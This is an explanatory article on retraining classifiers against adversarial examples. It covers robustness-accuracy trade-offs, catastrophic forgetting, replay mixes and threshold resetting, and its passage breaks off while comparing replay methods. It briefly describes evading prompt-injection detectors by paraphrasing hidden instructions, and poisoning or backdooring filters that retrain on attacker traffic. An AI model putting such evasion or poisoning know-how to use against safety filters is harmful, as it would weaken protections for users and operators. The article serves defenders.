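# Adversarial retraining of classifiers: preventing catastrophic forgetting and data poisoning

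## What is adversarial retraining, and what can go wrong?

Adversarial retraining means updating an already trained classifier on correctly labeled inputs that were designed to fool it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Companies use classifiers to filter spam, detect malware and, more recently, screen requests to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Attackers study these classifiers and find inputs that get past them. Retraining on those inputs often works against the attacks that produced them, but it can also cause new errors on ordinary inputs or make the classifier miss attacks it used to catch. Because attackers wrote the new examples, retraining on them also gives attackers some influence over the training data.

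### Scores, thresholds and adversarial examples

Most classifiers compute a score. A malware detector might give a file 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 and flag it because that is above a threshold its operator chose, such as 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files. An image classifier with ten classes computes ten scores (the raw scores are called logits) and picks the class with the highest score. In both cases, the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the internal numbers that turn an input into a score, until the boundary separates the training examples reasonably well.

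An adversarial example closely resembles an input the classifier gets right, but an attacker has altered it so that the classifier gets it wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes such attacks as "evasion" because they happen after training, when the classifier is in use. The standard image example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which adding a pattern too faint for people to notice changed a network's answer for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduce the picture.

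Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain how an invisible change can have this effect. Suppose an attacker can change each of $n$ values by at most $\epsilon$. Raising the values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights by the full $\epsilon$ increases the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, each value adds only 0.00007 to the score on average, but the total shift is about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

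Changes made to evade a detector can be visible, as long as the attack still works. For example, an attacker can paraphrase a malicious instruction hidden in a document without stopping it from working. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) considers this kind of evasion. For malware, *REPLICANT* (2026) describes a software agent that learns by trial and error, choosing at each step whether to modify a sample again or submit it to the detector.

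### Clean and benign inputs

A clean input is one that nobody has altered to fool the classifier, whatever its class. A benign input is a harmless one that a detector should let through. Malware that nobody has disguised to evade the detector is therefore clean but not benign.

Some papers use "benign" to mean "clean". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls unaltered images "benign", and *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) refers to "benign logits" in the same sense. This does little harm in image classification, where the pictures themselves aren't malicious. In malware detection, however, it can hide a loss in performance, because clean accuracy and the false-positive rate measure different things. Clean accuracy is the share of all unaltered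 inputs, both harmless files and undisguised malware, that the classifier gets right, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags.

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) describes retraining a language model that looks for security flaws in source code. The training mix contained disguised and undisguised flawed code, along with 500 harmless functions. After retraining, the model's detection rate on undisguised flawed code fell by 6.3 percentage points. A team that tracked only false alarms would have missed this drop, because false alarms are measured on harmless code.

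### The retraining loop

The retraining loop starts when attacks get past the classifier. Operators collect these attacks from logs, their own testers, or research papers that describe new methods. Someone then has to label each input according to what it really is, so disguised malware is labeled as malware even if the current detector classifies it as harmless.

At this point there may be only a handful of examples, so many teams generate synthetic variants of each, a step known as proliferation. Google does this to protect Workspace, its office software, from prompt injection, which is text planted in an email or document to make a language model follow an attacker's orders. Its engineers generate variants of new attacks, split them into training and validation sets, and retrain their machine-learning defences on the training set. If variants of one attack land in both sets, a good validation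 result may be a poor guide to how the defences will handle the next, unrelated attack. To get variety, *REPLICANT* instead gathers evasive samples throughout the agent's training, while the agent's strategy is still changing, and adds them to the detector's training set before each new round. The detector then trains on many versions of every malware sample and is less likely to overfit to one trick.

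The operator then mixes the new attacks with older data. Reusing old examples this way is called replay. The operator also chooses the proportion of each. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* makes this proportion an explicit parameter, from 0 (original data only) to 1 (attacks only).

The operator then fine-tunes the classifier, which means continuing to train it from its current weights instead of starting from scratch. This takes less training than the first round. Dai and colleagues, for example, trained their image models for 100 passes through the data at first and 10 for an update. The update shifts the classifier's scores, so a threshold that used to flag 0.5% of benign inputs may now flag more or fewer, and the operator has to set it again before release. Attackers then probe the new version, and the process repeats.

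### Adversarial training from scratch

Adversarial training is more demanding because the defender generates attacks on the current model at every training step and trains the model on them, rather than waiting for attackers. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version that gave equal weight to the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) on clean and on altered images. On handwritten digits, the error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so adversarial training does not necessarily reduce accuracy on clean images, at least on an easy task.

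Mądry and colleagues gave the method its usual mathematical form, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[W(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $x$ is an input with correct label $y$, $\theta$ denotes the weights, and $L$ is the loss. $W$ is the worst loss an attacker can cause on that input, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change $\delta$ that the attacker may make, such as all changes that move each pixel value by at most a fixed amount. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the defender looks for weights that make the average of this worst-case loss as small as possible. Any guarantee holds only for changes inside $\mathcal{S}$. If $\mathcal{S}$ allows only small pixel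 changes, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who rotates the image.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the permitted range around the image. It computes the gradient of the loss to find which direction of change in each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves every value a small step in that direction. If the result is outside the permitted range, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point (the "projection"). It then repeats the step and the projection, using a new gradient each time. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single large step.

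In the 2017 results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% and an adversarially trained one 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under attack, was 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps and 56.1% against FGSM. Because the figure varies with the attack, it means little unless the attack is named.

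Adversarial training with PGD is computationally demanding because every PGD step needs another gradient computation. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, put the computation at 8 to 10 times that of normal training. They propose training a network normally and using PGD only for a short fine-tuning at the end, so the line between adversarial training and retraining is not sharp. For a system already in service, the time retraining takes also matters. Dai and colleagues point out that a defender could train a new model from scratch on all known attacks whenever a new one appears, but the deployed model would stay exposed for longer. Fine-tuning fixes the vulnerability sooner, but it can cause the damage described below.

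### Errors on ordinary inputs

Retraining a detector to catch disguised attacks can also make it flag more harmless inputs. Even a small increase in the false-positive rate can matter when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and catches 95% of the attacks, or 950. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 benign requests, so about 16% of its flags are real attacks. If retraining raises the false-positive rate to 1.5% without changing the detection rate, false alarms rise to 14,985 and only about 6% of flags are real attacks.

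| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Attacks caught | 950 | 950 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 14,985 |
| Share of flags that are real attacks | about 16% | about 6% |

Accuracy over all requests falls only from 99.5% to 98.5%. Even if the new version caught every attack, it would catch just 50 more than before while raising 9,990 extra false alarms, and still only about 6% of flagged requests would be real attacks. Because attacks are rare in most traffic, NIST lists the need for very low false-positive rates among the particular difficulties of machine learning in cybersecurity.

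The extra alarms affect some users more than others. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, looks at benign prompts that contain security-related language. When the researchers added 419 such prompts to the training data, false alarms fell on similar, template-like prompts but persisted on benign prompts from outside sources, which are closer to what a working filter would see.

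### Lost robustness to earlier attacks

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains further on new data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, using a small network that learned to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. The network first trained on 17 sums involving the number one until it got all of them right, then trained on 17 sums involving two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its correct answers on the first set dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they fell to 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of them right.

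This happens because such networks store everything they learn in one shared set of weights, so training on the "twos" also changes the weights that store the "ones". Training adjusts the weights to fit the current data, and if the old examples are absent, the loss doesn't penalise changes that ruin performance on them. The network in the 1989 work did not have this problem when it learned old and new material together.

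A classifier can lose its defences against attacks in the same way. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD attacks and then on FGSM attacks. Its final accuracy against PGD was 17.14%, compared with 42.56% for a classifier trained on both together. FGSM itself may explain some of that gap, because Mądry and colleagues had found that networks trained on strong FGSM attacks can overfit to that method and gain no resistance to PGD. But accuracy against PGD also fell, to 15.19%, when Zhou and Hua followed PGD training with clean images alone, so a routine update that contains no attacks can remove a defence.

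### Corrupted training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. The attacker's usual difficulty is getting access to the training data. Adversarial retraining makes this easier because the operator collects inputs that attackers have sent and trains the model on them. It also depends on correct labels, and a person or program that labels thousands of deliberately confusing inputs will get some wrong.

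An attacker may want the classifier to fail broadly, or only on a few chosen inputs. He may also plant a backdoor, a weakness that appears only when the input contains a feature he has chosen, called the trigger. NIST notes that backdoor attacks, unlike the others in the literature, require control over both the training data and the finished model's inputs. Someone who sends requests to a filter that later retrains on its own traffic may well control both.

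## Why does accuracy on ordinary inputs fall?

Retraining a classifier on attacks can lower its accuracy on clean inputs for four reasons. Some features that help with clean inputs are easy for attackers to manipulate, so a robust classifier has to rely on them less. Training can also push the decision boundary further from the examples than the defence requires. An update can overwrite what the network learned from older data. A retraining set also usually contains a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does, which makes the classifier flag too many harmless inputs. All four can happen in the same update, but they need different remedies. For example, resetting a threshold is easy and can correct for a changed share of attacks, but it won't restore what the network has forgotten.

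### Features that attackers can manipulate

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ with equal probability. It has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ (say 0.95) and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

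One weak feature barely helps to predict the class, but the average of many predicts it well. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.04$, the average has a mean of $0.04y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class for more than 99.99% of inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right for 95%, so ordinary training favours the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.08, cannot flip the strong feature, which is either 1 or −1, but can move the mean of every weak feature from $0.04y$ to $-0.04y$. The averaging classifier is then wrong almost every time, while the classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier on this task, minimizing the loss under attack produces the classifier that uses only the strong feature, so training for robustness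 lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid the problem. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

When an attacker shifts the weak features of a class +1 input whose strong feature is correct, the input looks just like an unaltered class −1 input whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets the attacked input right must therefore get the unaltered one wrong. Inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as inputs with a wrong one (95% against 5%), so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

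Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, offer a way to measure the conflict in any classifier. They split robust error, the share of inputs that are wrong under attack, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary. Robust accuracy can therefore improve while clean accuracy falls, if the boundary error falls by more than the natural error rises.

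Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(X),Y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'}L\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big]$$

The first term in TRADES is the ordinary loss on the clean input $X$ with label $Y$. The second compares the classifier's output on $X$ with its output on an altered input $X'$, chosen within the permitted range to make the two outputs differ as much as possible. Because the second term doesn't involve the label, it penalises the classifier for changing its answer whether or not that answer was right, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues instead applies a single loss to the altered input and its label. In TRADES, the defender can choose how much clean accuracy to give up by setting $1/\lambda$.

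As a classifier becomes more robust, each further point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with different values of $1/\lambda$. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only about six more points, to 50.6%, but lowered clean accuracy by slightly more than the first increase had, to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same range of settings lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points in total. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the digits are an easier task.

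### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Zhang and colleagues also give an example of an unavoidable trade-off, but it shows the weakness of such examples, because the attack changes an input's true class. An adversarial example is supposed to keep its true class, as the panda did. The example divides a line into stripes as wide as the attacker's reach, with the two classes alternating. A classifier that is perfect on ordinary inputs fails on every input under attack, because the attacker can always move the input into the next stripe, where it belongs to the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, attacked or not.

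Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images overlap in this way. For each image in four standard datasets, they found the nearest image of a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212 apart, while the usual attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.031. In a dataset of house numbers, the closest pair was 0.094 apart after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257. In both datasets, the attack can move an image less than half the distance to the nearest image of another class.

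If members of different classes are always more than $2r$ apart and the attacker can move an input by at most $r$, there is a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and more than $2r$ from every other class. After an attack, it is at most $r$ from its own class and still more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

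The proof assumes that the classifier knows every possible member of every class, but a real classifier learns from a sample. Classes that are separated in pixel values can also be hard to learn, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect performance on new images. Their results still weaken the case for applying the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues to image benchmarks, because that theorem assumes two overlapping classes and an attacker who can move each weak feature by the full distance between the class averages.

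Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They argued that even if a perfect classifier exists, actual networks may rely on fragile features for their accuracy, and robust training would remove those features. They therefore disagree with Yang and colleagues less than it first appears, because a good classifier may exist even if current training methods cannot find it.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that learning from limited data is a large part of the difficulty. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, the gap was about 50 points, so much of the network's robustness on training images did not carry over to new ones. Robust overfitting, in which such gaps widen as training goes on, is one form of this problem. Yang and colleagues then tried dropout, which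 randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one part. With TRADES at its strongest setting, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and barely changed clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but didn't improve robustness.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how correctly labeled extra data can make a model worse. Its argument uses linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2). The only training example has features (0, 0, 1), so it reveals only the third weight. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 2). If the training data also includes an example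 with features (1, 1, 0) and its correct value, 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 2).

The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which happened to be correct before, is off by 0.5. The effect on average error depends on the inputs. If the two features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 10 respectively, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The error rises because there are too few examples to determine the weights, even though the new example is correct and a linear model can fit this task perfectly. With one more suitable example, the learner would recover the true weights and the error would fall to zero.

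If a shortage of data causes the drop in clean accuracy, the drop should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. But Tsipras and colleagues had reported that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, and began to reduce it as they added more. The two findings may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and others in which, for weak attacks, the drop first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. The experiments in that work were simulations, so this explanation is possible but not established.

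Raghunathan and colleagues study a remedy called robust self-training, which adds data without more human labels. The defender trains a normal classifier, uses it to label many unlabeled inputs, and then trains a robust classifier on those inputs and the original data. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found that this removed most of the trade-off in a small artificial problem. For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it never raises the error on clean inputs above that of the normal model. On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabeled images. The table splits their results as Zhang and colleagues proposed, with robust error measured against a 20-step PGD attack. The boundary errors are lower bounds, because a stronger attack might find more failures.

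| Training on CIFAR-10 | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Adversarial training | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
| TRADES | 16.0% | 28.6% | 44.6% |
| Adversarial training with self-training | 8.2% | 33.3% | 41.5% |
| TRADES with self-training | 10.3% | 26.6% | 36.9% |

Self-training reduced both kinds of error, which changing the settings in TRADES did not do. A normal classifier that also learned from the extra images had a natural error of 3.6%, so adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 points without the extra images. These results are from 2020 or earlier and illustrate the trade-off, not the best performance available today. Researchers are still trying to reconcile clean accuracy with robustness, for example in *Robust Alignment* (2026).

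The operator of a spam or malware filter has plenty of unlabeled traffic for self-training, but the current classifier would supply the labels, and it would label as harmless exactly those attacks that got past it. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured may not hold for these detectors either. A fraudulent email can copy a legitimate one almost word for word, so the two classes may overlap in every feature the filter uses. In that case, the filter needs other information, such as the sender's history.

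### Margins that are wider than necessary

The distance from an example to the decision boundary is called its margin. To resist every change of size $\epsilon$, a classifier needs a margin just over $\epsilon$ around each example. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin in some directions by more than necessary. This expands one class's region into those of neighbouring classes, so the classifier misclassifies some of their clean examples. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, reached a similar diagnosis and also proposed training for a more moderate margin.

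Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli limit the margin with what they call helper examples. As in ordinary adversarial training, the classifier learns to give each attacked image $x+\delta$ its correct label. It also trains on a helper example, $x+2\delta$, which doubles the change $\delta$. *HALO* (2025) explains that the helper's label is the class a normally trained classifier predicts for $x+\delta$. That label is usually wrong, because a normally trained classifier is easy to fool.

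Suppose $x$ shows a cat and the normal classifier classifies $x+\delta$ as a dog. The robust classifier then learns to classify $x+\delta$ as "cat" and $x+2\delta$ as "dog", which puts the boundary between them. Without the helper example $x+2\delta$, nothing in the loss stops the "cat" region from extending much further. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes the method as TRADES with an additional term for the helper examples.

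Training with helpers improves clean accuracy slightly. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a clean accuracy of 86.1% for a large CIFAR-10 network trained this way, and a robust accuracy of 51.8% against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Zhang and colleagues had reported a clean accuracy of 84.9% for the same network design with TRADES. The 1.2-point difference is only a rough guide because the experiments were separate, but *HALO* also says the method improves on the TRADES trade-off at a similar level of robustness. Normally trained networks reach about 95%, so wide margins can account for only part of the loss, at least to the extent that helpers can correct them.

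Training on helper examples also deliberately teaches the classifier to misclassify inputs just outside the permitted range. In the usual CIFAR-10 setting, an attack may change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. Helper examples double that to 16, and a person would generally still recognize the object in the image. This makes sense if the attacker cannot exceed the limit. Attacks on text or software filters often have no such limit, and there is no obvious way to double a change such as a paraphrase.

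### Forgetting during the update

The problems above can occur even when a classifier trains on all its data at once. Updating a classifier can also cause catastrophic forgetting. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on attacks speeds up this forgetting.

Mi and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and trained a network on the tasks one after another. They stored a small set of earlier images and replayed them while the network learned each new task. After the last task, they tested the network on all ten classes. To measure forgetting, they subtracted the network's final accuracy on each earlier task from its best accuracy on that task, then averaged the differences.

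When the network learned in stages with a memory of 200 images, normal training gave a final clean accuracy of 48.8%. Training on attacked versions of both the new and the stored images lowered clean accuracy to 28.2% and increased forgetting from 60.0 to 80.6 points, while robust accuracy rose from almost zero to 17.9%. When the network learned all ten classes together, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 91.8% to 79.3%. The drop was therefore about 21 points with staged learning and about 12 points with joint training. An operator can make the same comparison by training a second model from scratch on all the data. If that model's clean accuracy stays high and the updated model's doesn't, the update is the likely cause.

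Mi and colleagues attribute the extra drop in accuracy to the gradients of the standard classification loss. The network converts its logits into a probability for each class. The gradient for a wrong class's logit equals the probability the network gives that class, so a higher probability means a stronger push to lower the logit. Suppose a network that learned to recognize cars in an earlier task is now learning cats. It might give "car" a probability of 0.05 on a clean cat image and 0.40 after an attack, which would make the push against "car" eight times as strong. Because the classes share weights, the network also becomes less likely to recognize actual cars.

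To test this, Mi and colleagues recorded the size of the gradients for clean and attacked images throughout training. Attacked images consistently produced larger gradients, and the effect on old classes was strongest early in each new task. But gradient size combines the push on every class, so it doesn't isolate the push against old ones. Better evidence comes from the 2023 version of the paper, where adversarial training on the stored images alone reduced forgetting, while adversarial training on all images increased it. This fits the explanation, because attacked images of old classes push against the new classes instead.

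Their first correction weakens the push directly. Before computing the loss, they subtract an amount $v_i$ from the logit of each class $i$:

$$v_i=-\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}-\alpha_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training examples in class $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is an adjustable constant. Rare classes get a larger subtraction. If the memory holds 100 images of an old class and the new task has 5,000 of each new class, the old class's logit is reduced by $\log 50$, or about 3.9, more than a new class's, assuming equal $\alpha_i$. The old class then gets a much lower probability on a new image, so training on that image lowers its logit less. Training on stored images lowers the new classes' logits more. For classes that have yet to arrive, Mi and colleagues subtract the average of the amounts for old and current classes to protect those logits too.

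The second correction changes which images go into memory. A network trained repeatedly on the same few old images overfits to them, and the attacks generated during training then no longer closely resemble those generated against a jointly trained network. Mi and colleagues run a 10-step PGD attack on each image and count the steps at which the network misclassifies it. They store a random selection of the images with a count below five. This excludes examples very close to the boundary and needs almost no extra computation, because training already generates the attacks.

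With TRADES and a memory of 200 images, the two corrections together raised final clean accuracy from 22.4% to 43.3% and robust accuracy against PGD from 15.7% to 19.9%. Forgetting on clean images fell from 77.3 to 33.4 points. Most of the improvement came from the change to the logits. Without the adjustment for future classes, this change cut forgetting to 21.8 points and raised clean accuracy to 37.9%, which supports the explanation based on gradients. Adding the new rule for choosing stored images reduced forgetting further, to 10.3 points, but clean accuracy stayed at about 37%. The adjustment for future classes then raised clean accuracy to 43.3%, although forgetting rose again. The version with the least forgetting was less accurate because it also learned less from new tasks.

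The corrections helped less with the simpler form of adversarial training. With a memory of 200 images, they raised clean accuracy from 28.2% to 35.7%. Increasing the memory to 5,120 images, without any correction, raised it to 61.9%. The larger memory slightly reduced clean accuracy when combined with TRADES, but where an operator can keep more old data, doing so may help more than a correction.

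A malware or spam detector differs from this experiment because its two classes stay the same from one update to the next, but the same gradient calculation applies. Suppose a detector assigns a 0.9 probability of being benign to a disguised malware file and 0.05 to an undisguised one. The disguised file's gradient will push the "benign" score down 18 times as hard. If the update includes too few benign examples to counter this, the detector will begin to flag harmless files that share features with the disguised malware.

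### More attacks in training than in traffic

Even a detector that has forgotten nothing will raise more false alarms if attacks make up a larger share of its training data than of its traffic. For any input $x$, the odds that it is an attack depend on two things:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{attack})}{p(x\mid\text{benign})}+\log\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{benign})}$$

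The first term on the right compares how often attacks and benign inputs look like $x$. The second depends only on how common attacks are. If half the training data are attacks, the second term is $\log 1 = 0$. If attacks are 1% of real traffic, it should be $\log(1/99)$, or about −4.6. A detector trained on the balanced data therefore overestimates the log-odds by about 4.6 for every input.

This error is large when expressed as a probability. An input that the detector scores at 0.5 has only a 1% chance of being an attack in real traffic, and it would need a score of 0.99 to have an even chance. The operator can correct this without retraining by subtracting 4.6 from the log-odds or raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. The same calculation applies when comparing two versions of a detector. If attacks were 10% of the old training data and are 50% of the new, all scores rise by about 2.2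 in log-odds, and the old threshold will flag more inputs.

The correction is exact only if the training attacks resemble the attacks in traffic and the detector has learned the odds accurately. Retraining data often fail the first condition, because operators generate many variants of a few attacks. Setting the new threshold by measuring the false-positive rate on recent benign inputs is safer. If this restores the old false-positive rate and the detector still catches as many attacks as before, the changed mix was probably the only cause.

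Accuracy on ordinary inputs often falls because new attacks can look more like benign inputs than old attacks did. Suppose a detector uses a single feature that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with mean 0 for benign inputs and mean 4 for old attacks. If both classes are weighted equally, the best boundary is 2, which gives 2.3% false positives and catches 97.7% of the old attacks. Attackers then disguise their inputs so that their mean falls to 2, and the detector catches only half of them. Retraining on equal numbers of benign inputs and new attacks moves the boundary to 1, which raises detection of the new attacks to 84.1% but also raises the false-positive rate to 15.9%.

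The operator can move the boundary back by giving benign examples more weight. For these two distributions, the first term of the log-odds is $2x-2$. If benign examples count four times as much as attacks, the boundary lies where $2x-2=\log 4$, or $x=1.69$. The false-positive rate falls to 4.5% and the detection rate to 62.1%. In 1,000,000 requests, of which 1% are attacks, the new weighting would avoid about 112,000 false alarms and let through about 2,200 more attacks.

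| | Boundary | False-positive rate | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Benign weighted 4 to 1 | 1.69 | 4.5% | 62.1% |
| Benign weighted 99 to 1 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 9.7% |
| Better feature, same boundary as 4 to 1 | 1.69 | 4.5% | 90.4% |

A weight of 99 to 1 matches the true mix of traffic and produces the fewest errors overall, but the detector misses nine out of ten attacks. That weight makes sense only if a missed attack is no worse than a false alarm. An operator who chooses 4 to 1 is in effect treating a missed attack as about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The right weight therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is as well as on how common attacks are.

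Every weight in this example gives a point on the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, and moving the threshold would reach the same points. To reduce both, the detector needs a feature that better separates attacks from ordinary inputs. If a new feature put the average attack at 3 instead of 2, with the same spread, a boundary at 1.69 would still give 4.5% false positives but would catch 90.4% of attacks. A prompt-injection detector that reacts to suspicious words would need to learn to recognize whether the text is meant to instruct the model.

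## Which old data should be mixed in, and how much?

An operator who retrains a classifier on new attacks has to choose which older examples to replay with them. Old attacks help preserve earlier defences, and clean inputs help preserve ordinary accuracy. Experiments clearly show that leaving out old attacks harms the classifier, but there is much less evidence on the best proportions. For benign data, which examples are used can matter more than how many.

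### The replay loss

The loss for an update with replay is a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{update}}(\theta)=w_{\text{new}}\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+w_{\text{old}}\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta)+w_{\text{clean}}\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

Each $L$ on the right is the average loss on one group of examples, and the weights add up to 1. The term for new attacks makes the classifier learn them, the term for old attacks penalises forgetting earlier defences, and the clean term penalises errors on ordinary inputs.

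For a detector, it helps to split the clean term into one for benign examples, which keeps the false-positive rate down, and one for undisguised attacks, which keeps the detector able to catch ordinary malware or spam. Increasing only the weight on benign examples moves the boundary towards the attacks, as in the one-dimensional example above, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

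The weights need not match the number of examples in each group. Suppose an operator has 500 new attacks, 10,000 old attacks and 100,000 clean inputs. If the operator simply pooled them, new attacks would make up less than 0.5% of the data. If the operator instead samples the groups with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the classifier sees each new attack about 67 times as often as each clean input. It may then memorise those 500 attacks and learn little that helps it detect the next variant.

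Operators can store old attacks or, if they have the code that produced them, generate them again against the current model. Stored attacks can become less useful as the model changes. For example, this year's spam filter may easily catch an email that fooled last year's, so training on that email does little to stop a new version of the same trick. Image researchers can usually regenerate their attacks, but a spam filter's operator often has only the stored emails.

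### What happens without old attacks

Dai and colleagues tested replay on CIFAR-10 with four attacks introduced one at a time. The first is an $\ell_2$ attack, which limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The second, StAdv, warps the image by shifting pixels slightly. The third is an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels, the usual limit. The fourth, ReColor, changes the image's colours.

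The network first went through adversarial training against the $\ell_2$ attack. It then had a short update for each new attack, always continuing from the previous version. Dai and colleagues compared three kinds of update:

- New attack only: every training image carries the newest attack.
- Sampled replay: each batch of images carries one known attack, and attacks with a higher recent error rate come up more often. If the network errs on 30% of images under one attack and 60% under another, it trains on them in a ratio of 1 to 2. This rule comes from earlier work by Croce and Hein.
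- Worst-case replay: the defender runs every known attack on each image and trains on the one that causes the highest loss.

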